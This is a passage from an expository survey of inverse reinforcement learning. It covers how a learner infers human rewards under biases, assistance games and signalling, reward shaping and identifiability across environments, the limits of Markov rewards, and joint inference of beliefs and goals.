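She sets out for the café and stops for a doughnut. A learner that models her mistakes only as random error compares the undiscounted totals. Suppose β is 1 and the learner assigns equal prior probability to two hypotheses, that she prefers the café by 6 points and that she prefers doughnuts by 6 points. Someone who prefers the café by that much would stop at the shop only 0.25% of the time, so after one lapse the learner assigns a 99.75% probability to her preferring doughnuts. After a second lapse, that rises to 99.999%. More observations of the same kind make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

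A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting expects a person who prefers the café to stop at the doughnut shop 97.5% of the time. A person who prefers doughnuts would stop almost every time, so seeing someone stop lowers the probability that she prefers the café only from 50% to about 49%. The learner has to look at other parts of her behaviour to learn more. In a similar case in the paper, a walker named Alice sets out for the café although one branch of the doughnut shop is closer to where she starts, and then stops at a second branch on the way. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not very much more, or she would have walked past the shop.

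Evans and colleagues also gave their model three outings by one person, who went to a doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model assigned a 0.59 probability that she preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. When 50 people judged the same outings, 54% thought she preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so an even split is quite possible. In another experiment, 71 people each wrote explanations for one of two single outings. The three kinds of cause they mentioned most often were also the three that the model ranked highest, and both the participants and the model put false beliefs and plain preferences ahead of time inconsistency.

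These experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble those of human observers, who could also be wrong about the walker. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority. Researchers must also specify the possible biases in advance and decide that the undiscounted total is what she really values. Someone who thought her preference at the shop door was the authentic one would interpret the same walk differently.

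### Watching someone who is still learning

So far, the person's way of choosing has stayed the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person whose choices improve with experience, such as a user of a film service who is still discovering which genres she likes. The service records what she watches but not how much she enjoys it.

One assumption the paper makes is that such a user is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. The service can then do almost as well as she does by predicting a reward of 1 for whatever she chose last and 0 for everything else, and so recommending her last choice. If each choice is worth between 0 and 1, the service's total regret exceeds hers by at most 1. With several states, the service copies her last choice in each state, and the excess is at most the number of states.

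This rule requires no insight into her values beyond her favourite option, and the paper proves that low regret alone can't guarantee any more. If she always watches a thriller, she has no regret whether thrillers are worth 1 and everything else 0, or all genres are worth the same. The difference matters once the service runs out of thrillers, but any estimate it makes must be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of these cases, however long it watches her.

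Softmax choice adds information about the other options. If her estimates approach the true values and she chooses by softmax, she will keep watching every genre at a rate that depends on its value. Say she settles at 70% thrillers, 20% comedies and 10% documentaries. With β = 1, thrillers are worth ln(70/20), or 1.25, more than comedies, and comedies are worth ln(20/10), or 0.69, more than documentaries. The paper proves that if she learns quickly enough, the average error of this method shrinks to zero. In the paper's example, the slowest-shrinking part of the error bound comes from the limited number of observed choices, not from her early ignorance. Values are hardest to estimate for genres she almost never picks.

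The service has to know β, since with β = 2 the same percentages would imply gaps half as large. It also has to assume that her less frequent choices reflect how much she values those genres. If she watches documentaries only when her sister visits, the 0.69 means little. The paper acknowledges that softmax is an awkward model of limited rationality, because a perfect softmax chooser would need exact estimates of every option's value.

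### Behaviour that is meant to teach

Ordinary IRL assumes that people act as though nobody were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that acting this way is an inefficient way to teach. For example, someone who makes her morning coffee as quickly as possible doesn't show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee. The robot also shouldn't simply adopt the reward function it infers from her behaviour, because it would then try to get coffee for itself instead of bringing it to her.

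In an assistance game, a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the parameter θ that determines it. Both know the prior over θ, and each sees what the other does. Because they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot about θ, and the robot has a reason to learn. The best pair of policies is the solution to a POMDP whose hidden state includes θ. The robot needs to track only the current state and its posterior over θ.

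In one example, each paperclip is worth θ to a person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If she ignored the robot, she would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1, which is 0.02 less. However, after seeing two staples the robot would make 90 more, worth 45.9, while after seeing one of each it would make 50 of each, worth 50. Her best policy is therefore to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

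The same action therefore supports different inferences in the two cases. Choosing one of each implies θ = 0.5 if she is acting for herself, and a θ anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55 if she is acting with the robot in mind. Bayes' rule applies in both cases, but P(action | θ) differs because in the second case her choice also depends on what the robot will conclude from it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two ways of teaching a robot by demonstration, using a simulated grid and 500 random reward functions. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes the demonstrator is pursuing reward rather than teaching. An expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, while an instructive one also visited other good areas. The instructive demonstrations led to lower regret and worked best when the robot assumed an intermediate level of noise in the demonstrator's behaviour.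 A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that assumes perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many reward functions that fit the same path. The teacher in these tests was an algorithm that knew how the robot learned, and few human teachers have that knowledge.

### Reading a signal in one move

Solving an assistance game exactly usually takes too much computation. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies games in which a person can reveal her goal with a single action. In one example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, with two blocks already in place. Shape 1 needs both remaining blocks at the side, while Shape 2 needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order. The person places one block and the robot places the other.

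If the person ignores the robot, she always places her block at the side when she wants shape 1, and is equally likely to choose either position when she wants shape 2. If the robot assumes this and sees her place a block at the side, it can raise its probability for shape 1 from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). With a prior of 0.2, the probability rises to at most 0.33, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes shape 2. It also completes shape 2 if she puts her block on top. Whenever the prior is below one third, she cannot get shape 1, however rational the robot believes her to be.

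The solution is for the robot to assume she has thought about how a robot like this would respond. If she wants shape 2, she has a slight reason to put her block on top, because a block at the side might lead the robot to choose shape 1. This reason exists only if she imagines a robot whose choices are somewhat random. A robot that expects her to act on this reason can treat a block at the side as a sign of shape 1 and a block on top as a sign of shape 2. If she is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain after one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of mutual reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies whenever each goal has its own signals and signalling does not reduce the reward.

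The robot learns less from less rational people. A block at the side raises the probability of shape 1 from the same prior of 0.2 to 71% if the person's β is 5, but only to 31% if it is 1, with β = 1 for the imagined robot in both cases.

The robot can also do worse if it wrongly assumes that she is signalling. Suppose she wants shape 2 four times out of five and pays no attention to the robot. In half of the games where she wants shape 2, she puts her block at the side, and a robot that treats this as a certain signal builds the wrong shape. This happens in 40% of all games, while the robot that always builds shape 2 is wrong in only 20%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac emphasise control instead. With the signalling robot, she can always get the shape she wants, whatever the robot believed beforehand, which is what they mean by "corrigible". This is an advantage once she knows the signals,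 but the paper includes no tests of whether people would learn them.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

A person and an assistant could also work out their signals through repeated play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for this setting. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts, and the assistant responds to her action. Her preference can change between rounds, but not in reaction to earlier play.

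Searching directly for the best pair of policies is infeasible even in small games. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs. Instead, an algorithm on the person's side plans for both players but rarely changes its plan. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each action the person might take, and these learners adapt when the plan changes.

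Over T rounds, the two algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks to zero. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets her communicate a policy to the assistant through a series of actions, the shortfall grows only as about √T, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can improve on the 63% unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for many problems widely believed to be hard.

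Their guarantees assume that the person also follows an algorithm and that the assistant sees the reward after every round, which the household robot does not.

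## How the environment's dynamics limit what behaviour reveals

Even if a robot could watch its owner indefinitely and knew the floor plan, her discount factor and exactly how she turns values into actions, her behaviour would still fit many reward functions. Her trips across the rug were an example, since every crossing also saved two steps. Every environment has some version of this problem, because an action has its own value as well as consequences, and people choose the two together.

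### One choice, two explanations

A person at a fork in a path, s, can go left (action a) to a garden, g, or right (action b) to a hall, h. She receives the reward for the place she reaches, and the walk ends. The discount factor is 1, so later rewards count in full. She may like the view along the left path, which gives her a reward of 1, and care about nothing else. Or the left path may be muddy, which gives her a reward of −4, while the garden gives her a reward of 5.

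| | She likes the view | She likes the garden |
|---|---|---|
| Left path (a) | 1 | −4 |
| Right path (b) | 0 | 0 |
| Garden (g) | 0 | 5 |
| Hall (h) | 0 | 0 |
| Left minus right, as the paths run now | 1 | 1 |
| Left minus right, with destinations swapped | 1 | −9 |

Under both reward functions, going left is worth 1 more than going right, so a softmax chooser with β = 1 goes left 73% of the time under either. Watching her therefore doesn't change the prior odds between them. The difference matters once someone reroutes the paths so that the left one leads to the hall and the right one to the garden. She should still go left if she likes the view, but if she likes the garden she should go right, and a robot that still takes her left gives her 9 less reward than going right would.

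### Why her behaviour stays the same

The second reward function is a shaped version of the first. To shape a reward function R, pick any number F(s) for each state, with F equal to 0 once the episode has ended, and set

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + F(s) − γ E[F(s′)]

Here γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and E averages over the next states that action a might lead to. In the example, F is 5 for the garden and 0 everywhere else. The left path's reward therefore drops from 1 to −4, and the garden's rises from 0 to 5. Shaping subtracts reward from the step that leads to a state and adds it back when the agent arrives.

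The proof that this changes no behaviour is short. Let Q(s, a) be the value of an action followed by optimal behaviour, as in Bayesian IRL. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, ·)]

where the maximum runs over her actions in the next state. Now replace R with R′ and guess that the new values are Q(s, a) + F(s). The right-hand side becomes

R(s, a) + F(s) − γ E[F(s′)] + γ E[max Q(s′, ·) + F(s′)]

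The two F(s′) terms cancel, leaving Q(s, a) + F(s), as guessed. This is the only solution if γ is below 1 or every episode ends. Every action in state s gains the same amount, F(s), so the best action stays the same. For a softmax chooser, the gain multiplies the numerator and denominator of the formula by the same factor, exp(β × F(s)), so the probabilities don't change. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the matching proof for someone who expects to keep choosing by softmax.

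Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit the result for optimal policies to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). In that version, the reward can also depend on the state the person reaches, and shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics. At the fork, this would mean subtracting 5 from her reward for entering the garden by either path, and rerouting the paths would then make no difference. But a learner that has only seen the left path lead to the garden can't tell a penalty for taking that path from a penalty for entering the garden. Skalse and colleagues' definitions imply that the reward for a transition that never happens can take any value.

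### How much remains open

For softmax choosers, shaping is the whole of the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the learner knows the dynamics, the discount factor, β and the person's policy π. They prove that for any choice of a value v(s) for each state, exactly one reward function produces both the policy and those values:

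R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Any two solutions therefore differ by a shaping, with F equal to the difference between their values of v. With 20 states and five actions, the learner must infer 100 rewards. The policy provides four independent probabilities per state, or 80 numbers, which leaves 20 undetermined, one per state. Kang reports that Magnac and Thesmar had already proved essentially the same result for economists' choice models in 2002.

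Observing more behaviour in the same environment doesn't help with those 20. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the squared error in a learned reward can shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, but their error measure excludes changes in the reward that leave behaviour the same.

The simplest solution sets v to 0 everywhere. It scores each action by the logarithm of how often she takes it, so it is little more than a record of her habits. Yet *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that any reward function that fits her behaviour, including this one, gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. Shaping adds F of the starting state to the value of both policies, so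 the difference doesn't change. A robot that will only work in one unchanging house therefore doesn't need to resolve the ambiguity. More generally, Skalse and colleagues state that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. At the fork, this holds when the robot plans for the present paths but not when it plans for the rerouted ones.

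### Assuming that only states matter

Assuming that rewards depend only on the state reduces the ambiguity. A shaping must then add the same amount to the reward for every action in a given state, which requires E[F(s′)] to be the same for all of those actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if only constant F meet this requirement in every state.

When each action has only one possible outcome, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if all the states form a single linked group, where two states are linked whenever the person can choose between them as her next step. Suppose a lorry driver spends each day on one of several routes and each night in one of several hotels. The hotels are linked to each other and so are the routes, but no hotel is linked to a route. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every hotel and subtracting 10 from the reward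 of every route changes none of her choices. An observer can therefore learn from her choices which hotels and which routes she prefers, but not whether she would rather drive or rest. If she could also choose to spend a day in the hotel, the two groups would be linked.

Some neural-network methods depend on this assumption. Fu and colleagues designed adversarial IRL (2017) to separate the reward from the shaping during training. Kang argues that it can do so only if rewards depend on states alone, each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum.

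The assumption may also be false. At the fork, it leaves only one explanation, that the garden is worth 1 more than the hall, so the learner predicts that she will go right after the rerouting. If she instead likes the view from the left path, this prediction is wrong, even though the explanation is unique and fits her past behaviour perfectly.

Economists often fix the reward of one action, such as doing nothing, in every state instead. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction on people's preferences, which seems right for describing behaviour under the present dynamics. But if the learner fixes the garden's reward at 0 when she values it at 5, the learner will make wrong forecasts for the rerouted paths, however well it fitted her behaviour on the old ones.

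### Two kinds of ambiguity

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the problem into two parts. One is representational ambiguity, which arises because the same values can be written in different ways. For someone who always acts optimally, the state rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) lead to the same behaviour in every possible environment. Amin and Singh consider this ambiguity superficial. They also accept that no experiment can rule out a constant reward, because it makes all behaviour optimal.

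Experimental ambiguity comes from not having seen the agent in enough environments. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or a second square, y, may be slightly rewarding too, so that the agent passes through it when it lies on a shortest path. The agent's behaviour in a maze with different walls shows that y is rewarding. Its behaviour in another shows that it prefers y when reaching x takes at least 11 steps and reaching y takes at most four.

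If β is known, a softmax chooser's behaviour also reveals the scale of her rewards, because doubling them would make her choices more consistent. Adding a constant to every state's reward leaves behaviour unchanged in Amin and Singh's environments only because they never end, unlike the earlier delivery game.

### Watching the same person in two environments

Let D be how much more the left path is worth than the right one, and G how much more the garden is worth than the hall. Before the rerouting, her choices reveal only that D + G = 1. Her choices in the rerouted environment also reveal D − G, which is enough to determine both D and G. If she still favours the left path by 1, then D = 1 and G = 0. If she favours the right path by 9, then D = −4 and G = 5.

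A different discount factor can also reveal whether a person likes the view or the garden. Someone with the same values who gives the next step half weight would base her choice on D + 0.5G. If she likes the view, she still favours the left path by 1, but if she likes the garden, she now favours the right path by 1.5. In practice, this requires finding two people with the same values and different, known degrees of patience.

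Cao and colleagues prove the general result for softmax choosers, that behaviour in two environments with different dynamics or discount factors identifies the reward up to a constant, provided the environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simple description of when this fails. A nontrivial shaping in the first environment produces the same reward function as a nontrivial shaping in the second, so behaviour in neither environment reveals the change.

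*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a computer can run. The test builds a matrix from the two sets of dynamics and discount factors, with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each state in each environment. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1, one less than its number of columns. The difference of one corresponds to the undetermined constant. All 100 randomly generated cases in the paper, with 18 states and five actions, passed the test. So did a 100-square grid in which a random move replaced the intended one 20% of the time in one version and 40% in the other.

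Passing the test isn't always enough in practice. Suppose the rerouting sends each path to the other's destination only 1% of the time. Her choices then reveal D + 0.98G, which differs from D + G by only 0.02G. An error of 0.1 in measuring that difference becomes an error of 5 in G. Both papers warn about this sensitivity.

The person must also have the same values in both environments and know how the second one works. If she keeps turning left because she hasn't noticed the new signposts, the learner will conclude that she loves the view. The theorems take the human model as given, and varying the environment doesn't remove the separate ambiguity about which of her choices are mistakes.

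### People who never choose at random

These calculations used the size of her preference, which the learner inferred from how often she took the worse path. Someone who always takes the better path reveals only which path she prefers. If she goes left both before and after the rerouting, the learner knows that D is positive and larger in magnitude than G. Both D = 1, G = 0 and D = 100, G = 99 fit this.

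Cao and colleagues conclude that behaviour of this kind reveals very little about the reward. In a single environment, a learner could assign any positive reward to each action the person takes and 0 to all the others, and the person's behaviour would still be optimal. Random errors don't help if they occur at a fixed rate, like the 3% in Boutilier's model of answers, because the rate is the same for large and small differences in value. Rolland and colleagues extend their results to a wider family of smoothly randomised choices, but acknowledge that real people don't follow the idealised model.

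A very reliable softmax chooser causes the same difficulty in practice. With β = 10 and a difference of 1, she takes the worse path about once in 22,000 walks. By the theorem, her policy contains the information, but a robot would need a long time to observe it.

An experimenter who can change the environment repeatedly can still measure how strong a preference is. Amin and Singh first find the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time. For every other state, they then let the agent either stay there or take a gamble that leads to the best or worst state, and adjust the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. This is the standard gamble from preference elicitation, with the agent's actions in place of stated answers. The number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted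 error.

Amin and Singh think it unrealistic that a learner could control the dynamics this freely. If the learner has to choose from a fixed set of environments, it can at each step pick the one guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. This needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy. They also measured how badly a learner can do with a single environment, using simulated 10 × 10 mazes in which the best square was worth 10. Even with the best of 100 random mazes and the best settings they tried, the largest error in the learned rewards was above 5.

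### Learning from a sequence of tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) divides a person's reward into a known part specific to each task, such as points for parking a car, and an unknown part that is the same in every task, such as a penalty for boxing in the neighbours. The person acts optimally for the sum of the two. Because the known part has fixed units, the learner can recover the unknown part, including its scale, up to an additive constant.

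If the agent can choose the tasks, it can use one simple environment throughout. In each state, the person chooses either to stay for good or to move to a reference state worth 0. The agent varies a known bonus for staying and observes her choice. If each state's unknown reward lies between −1 and 1, every task halves the range of possible rewards for all the states at once. After seven tasks, the agent knows every reward to within 0.01, however many states there are.

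In the other setting, the tasks can arrive in any order, including the worst one for the agent. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) around the reward functions it still considers possible, and acts on the reward function at the centre. Each demonstration rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the agent draws a smaller ellipsoid around the remaining half.

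Amin and colleagues prove that the agent needs at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) demonstrations, where d is the number of states or reward features. With ten features and an ε of 0.1, that is about 1,065, however many tasks the agent faces. This is a worst-case limit, and the typical number may be far lower. But they also show that any algorithm makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

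The agent may never identify the reward in this setting. If the same task comes up every day, it can copy the first demonstration and learn nothing more, which works until the task changes. The guarantee also relies on the person to notice when the agent falls short. The paper suggests that a shortfall she doesn't notice shouldn't count as a mistake, though she might disagree if she discovers it later.

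### Choosing environments so that the reward transfers

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined the choice of environments with softmax behaviour. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert chooses actions by softmax with a known β. Their learner chooses from a fixed set of dynamics and receives a limited number of demonstrations. It aims to find a reward function that leads to good policies under all of those dynamics, even if some of the individual rewards are wrong.

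The learner first tries each of the dynamics on the menu in turn, because it can't yet tell which would be informative. It then repeatedly picks the dynamics under which the expert's behaviour would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After the first phase, the loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The size of the menu affects only the length of the first phase. If the assumed β is wrong, the guarantees still hold, but with an additional error.

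In simulations with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The version that skipped the phase often picked mazes where the expert couldn't reach any goal. When such a maze was otherwise open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally good.

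Villin and colleagues also trained learners on a varied set of ten dynamics and tested the learned rewards on 1,000 others. The worst-case loss was 0.126 without the first phase of their method, 0.136 with it, 0.196 when learners took the dynamics in turn and 0.244 when they used only one. The theory doesn't cover the version without the first phase, which did best, and the researchers suspect that this phase is longer than it needs to be. All the experts were simulated, and the environments were small enough to solve exactly.

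For dynamics outside the set available for demonstrations, the guarantee includes an error that more demonstrations can't reduce. This error comes from parts of the reward that affect behaviour under the new dynamics but under none of the available ones. Reducing it would require changing which dynamics are available, because choosing well among the existing ones doesn't help.

### What nobody could influence

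Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything a person does, her behaviour cannot fully identify her reward, however many such environments she is observed in. Her choices can show that she prefers carrying an umbrella to getting her coat wet when it rains, but not how much she values a dry day.

Ambiguity about the reward often does no harm. In a simulated grid with wind, watching experts under four different wind patterns was enough to find optimal policies for other patterns, although the reward remained ambiguous. Rolland and colleagues show that the learned reward transfers to a new environment if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further.

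A robot that can do things its owner never could may fail this condition. Suppose the owner has always lived in flats where the landlord sets the heating. Her behaviour shows when she puts on a jumper, but not how much she values a warm room, which a robot with access to the boiler needs to know. The robot would learn more about this by watching her use a thermostat for a few weeks than by watching her put on jumpers for years.

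## When the assumed decision process is wrong

A learner that models a person's choices with an MDP usually assumes that her goal is a reward on present states and actions, that she knows the dynamics, that the state includes everything she responds to, and that her values stay the same. If one of these assumptions is false, Bayes' rule still produces a posterior, but the inferred reward function tends to contain the error because it is the part of the model the learner can adjust.

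### Goals that depend on the past

Each morning, a mother gives the front seat of the car to whichever of her two children, Ana or Ben, sat in the back the day before. If the learner's state records only that both children are waiting, every morning looks the same. The learner sees each child in front half the time and, assuming softmax choice, concludes that she values the two outcomes equally. A self-driving car that acted on this inference could put Ana in front every day and expect no loss.

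Adding yesterday's front passenger to the state fixes the model. There are now two states, and a reward for seating the other child explains her choices. But if she tries to keep the last ten mornings even, the state has to record ten passengers, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Behaviour in one environment leaves one number per state undetermined, so the learner now has 1,024 undetermined numbers instead of one. It would also need almost three years of mornings to see every state once. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives this kind of growth as a reason to doubt that rewards on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning.

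They also proved that some goals can't be expressed by a Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the latest experience. Suppose an owner wants her robot to keep to the same side in every corridor, but doesn't mind which side. A Markov reward that makes both habits optimal must make left and right equally good in every corridor, so a robot that switches sides between corridors is also optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses this argument for the task "always go in the same direction", and adds that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. Abel and colleagues provide efficient algorithms that, for a given environment and goal, find a suitable Markov reward or determine that none exists.

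### What a reward function requires of preferences

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. It starts from a person's preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over finite histories. The first four conditions in the table are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for expected utility, and the fifth is new.

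| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She prefers one of any two prospects or is indifferent | She can't compare a gain in justice with a gain in happiness |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third doesn't change their ranking | She gives extra weight to certainty |
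| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | She accepts no risk of a fatal accident, however small |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting a step t before two histories multiplies her strength of preference between them by γ(t), from 0 to 1 | She wants her children to take turns |

The first four axioms guarantee a utility function u over whole histories, such that she prefers whichever prospect has the higher expected utility. One can then define the reward for a step as the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But computing that reward may require remembering the entire history. With the fifth axiom, the utility of a step t followed by a history h becomes

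u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is a Markov reward and γ(t) is a discount factor that can differ between steps. Bowling and colleagues proved that r and γ exist if and only if all five axioms hold, and also wrote the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

The mother satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth. For a single morning, she is indifferent between Ana and Ben, so her strength of preference is 0. Once Ana has had a turn, the mother prefers Ben, so her strength of preference is positive, and no discount factor can turn 0 into a positive number.

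### Preferences that break the axioms

The theorem leaves open whether people's goals satisfy the axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) doubt that they always do. Some values may not be comparable, which would violate completeness. Suppose a woman can't compare a career in music with one in law, and when forced to choose she picks each half the time. A softmax learner infers that she values the careers equally. It then predicts that a slightly higher salary in law would make her more likely to choose law, but she may be just as torn as before.

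The objection to the independence axiom comes from the Allais paradox. Many people would take $1 million for certain over a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people would often take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. If nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second implies the reverse. A learner that assumes expected utility has to treat at least one choice as a mistake. The learner could instead count the disappointment of missing out on a guaranteed $1 million as part of the outcome, but this also enlarges the state and gives the learner more values to estimate.

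Continuity fails if one aim takes absolute priority over another. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a 1954 theorem by Hausner, which shows that preferences satisfying the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms correspond to a list of utilities. The person compares prospects by the first utility and uses the next only to break a tie. The paper's "Safety First" axiom makes any chance of a critically unsafe outcome worse than none, and leads to a list of two utilities. In its planning example, the agent gives up a high reward when the other route is safer, but takes the reward when both routes are equally safe.

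Suppose a mother who ranks her child's safety strictly above everything else turns down a gain of 10 because it carries a 1% risk of seriously injuring her child. A learner that assumes ordinary numerical rewards infers that the injury has a reward below −1,000. If it settles on −2,000, it will accept a one-in-a-million risk of the injury for any gain above 0.002, even though she would refuse. But few parents have such a strict ranking, since anyone who drives a child to the cinema accepts a small risk to see a film. A large finite penalty probably describes most people better. An agent with a strict ranking would also let tiny differences in safety decide almost everything it did.

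Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences over behaviour to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing until someone specifies how rewards combine over time and chance. Suppose a stain scores −20 in the coffee robot example. With a discount factor of 0.9, going round the rug is worth 7.29 and crossing it is worth 7. With a discount factor of 0.8, going round is worth only 5.12 and crossing is worth 6. If a learner infers the −20 using one discount factor and a planner uses it with the other, the robot will act on a preference its owner doesn't have, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

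### Reading a mistake as a wish

A woman reaches a crossroads. A café on the right is open and worth 1 to her. The street on the left leads to a bookshop that is closed today, but she thinks it is open, and she turns left. The learner assigns equal prior probability to two possible goals. Either she wants a book or she enjoys walking down that street, and each would be worth 4 to her.

Suppose the learner knows that the shop is closed and assumes that she knows too. If she wanted a book, going left would get her nothing, so a softmax chooser with β = 1 would turn left only 27% of the time. If she enjoyed the walk, she would do it 95% of the time. The learner therefore becomes 78% confident that she enjoys the walk. If the shop keeps irregular hours and she makes the same mistake on three days, its confidence rises to 98%, and a robot with this belief has no reason to tell her that the shop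 is closed.

A better learner infers her goal and her beliefs together. In *Bayesian theory of mind*, as cognitive scientists call this approach, the observer considers every combination of the two. For a belief that stays the same while she acts, the rule given in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) comes down to

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(belief) × the product of P(action | belief, goal) over her actions

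Suppose the learner assumes a 50% chance that she thinks the shop is open, whatever her goal. After she turns left, it assigns a 39% probability to her wanting a book, instead of 22%. Then she tries the door. If the learner expects 95% of people who want a book and think the shop is open to try the door, and 5% of everyone else, the probability that she wants a book rises to 91%.

### Inferring what people believe about the dynamics

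Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tried to learn such mistaken beliefs from behaviour. They first observed a person doing tasks with known rewards. Assuming softmax choice, they inferred the dynamics under which her actions would make sense. They then kept those dynamics fixed while inferring what she wanted in new tasks.

Observing a person on a single known task is not enough to infer what she believes her actions do. If she always heads for the same target, the learner can explain everything she does by supposing that she thinks every action leads straight there. Several tasks with different targets rule out this explanation. Another remedy is a prior that restricts the results she expects to ones that some action could really produce.

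In a simulated grid world, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of users with false beliefs about the dynamics. A method that first inferred those beliefs from known tasks, then used them to infer rewards, was accurate. Estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than the two-step method.

Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The learner found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. It used this version to work out where each player was trying to go, then chose the thruster that would take the craft there under the real physics. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed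 less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

The result shows that the inferred dynamics were useful, but not that the players believed them. Someone who understands the physics but can't react quickly enough might play the same way, and the assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which could help such a player. Reddy and colleagues mention that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the full calculation is too hard. The experiment with people tested assistance, not whether the learner could recover unknown rewards. Its model of the physics had only seven adjustable numbers, far fewer than a model of someone's beliefs about daily life would need.

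### When beliefs and values can be separated

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews how economists and computer scientists approach this problem. In the earlier case with 20 states and five actions, a person's policy left 20 numbers undetermined even though the learner knew the dynamics. Unrestricted beliefs about the dynamics add another 1,900 unknowns.

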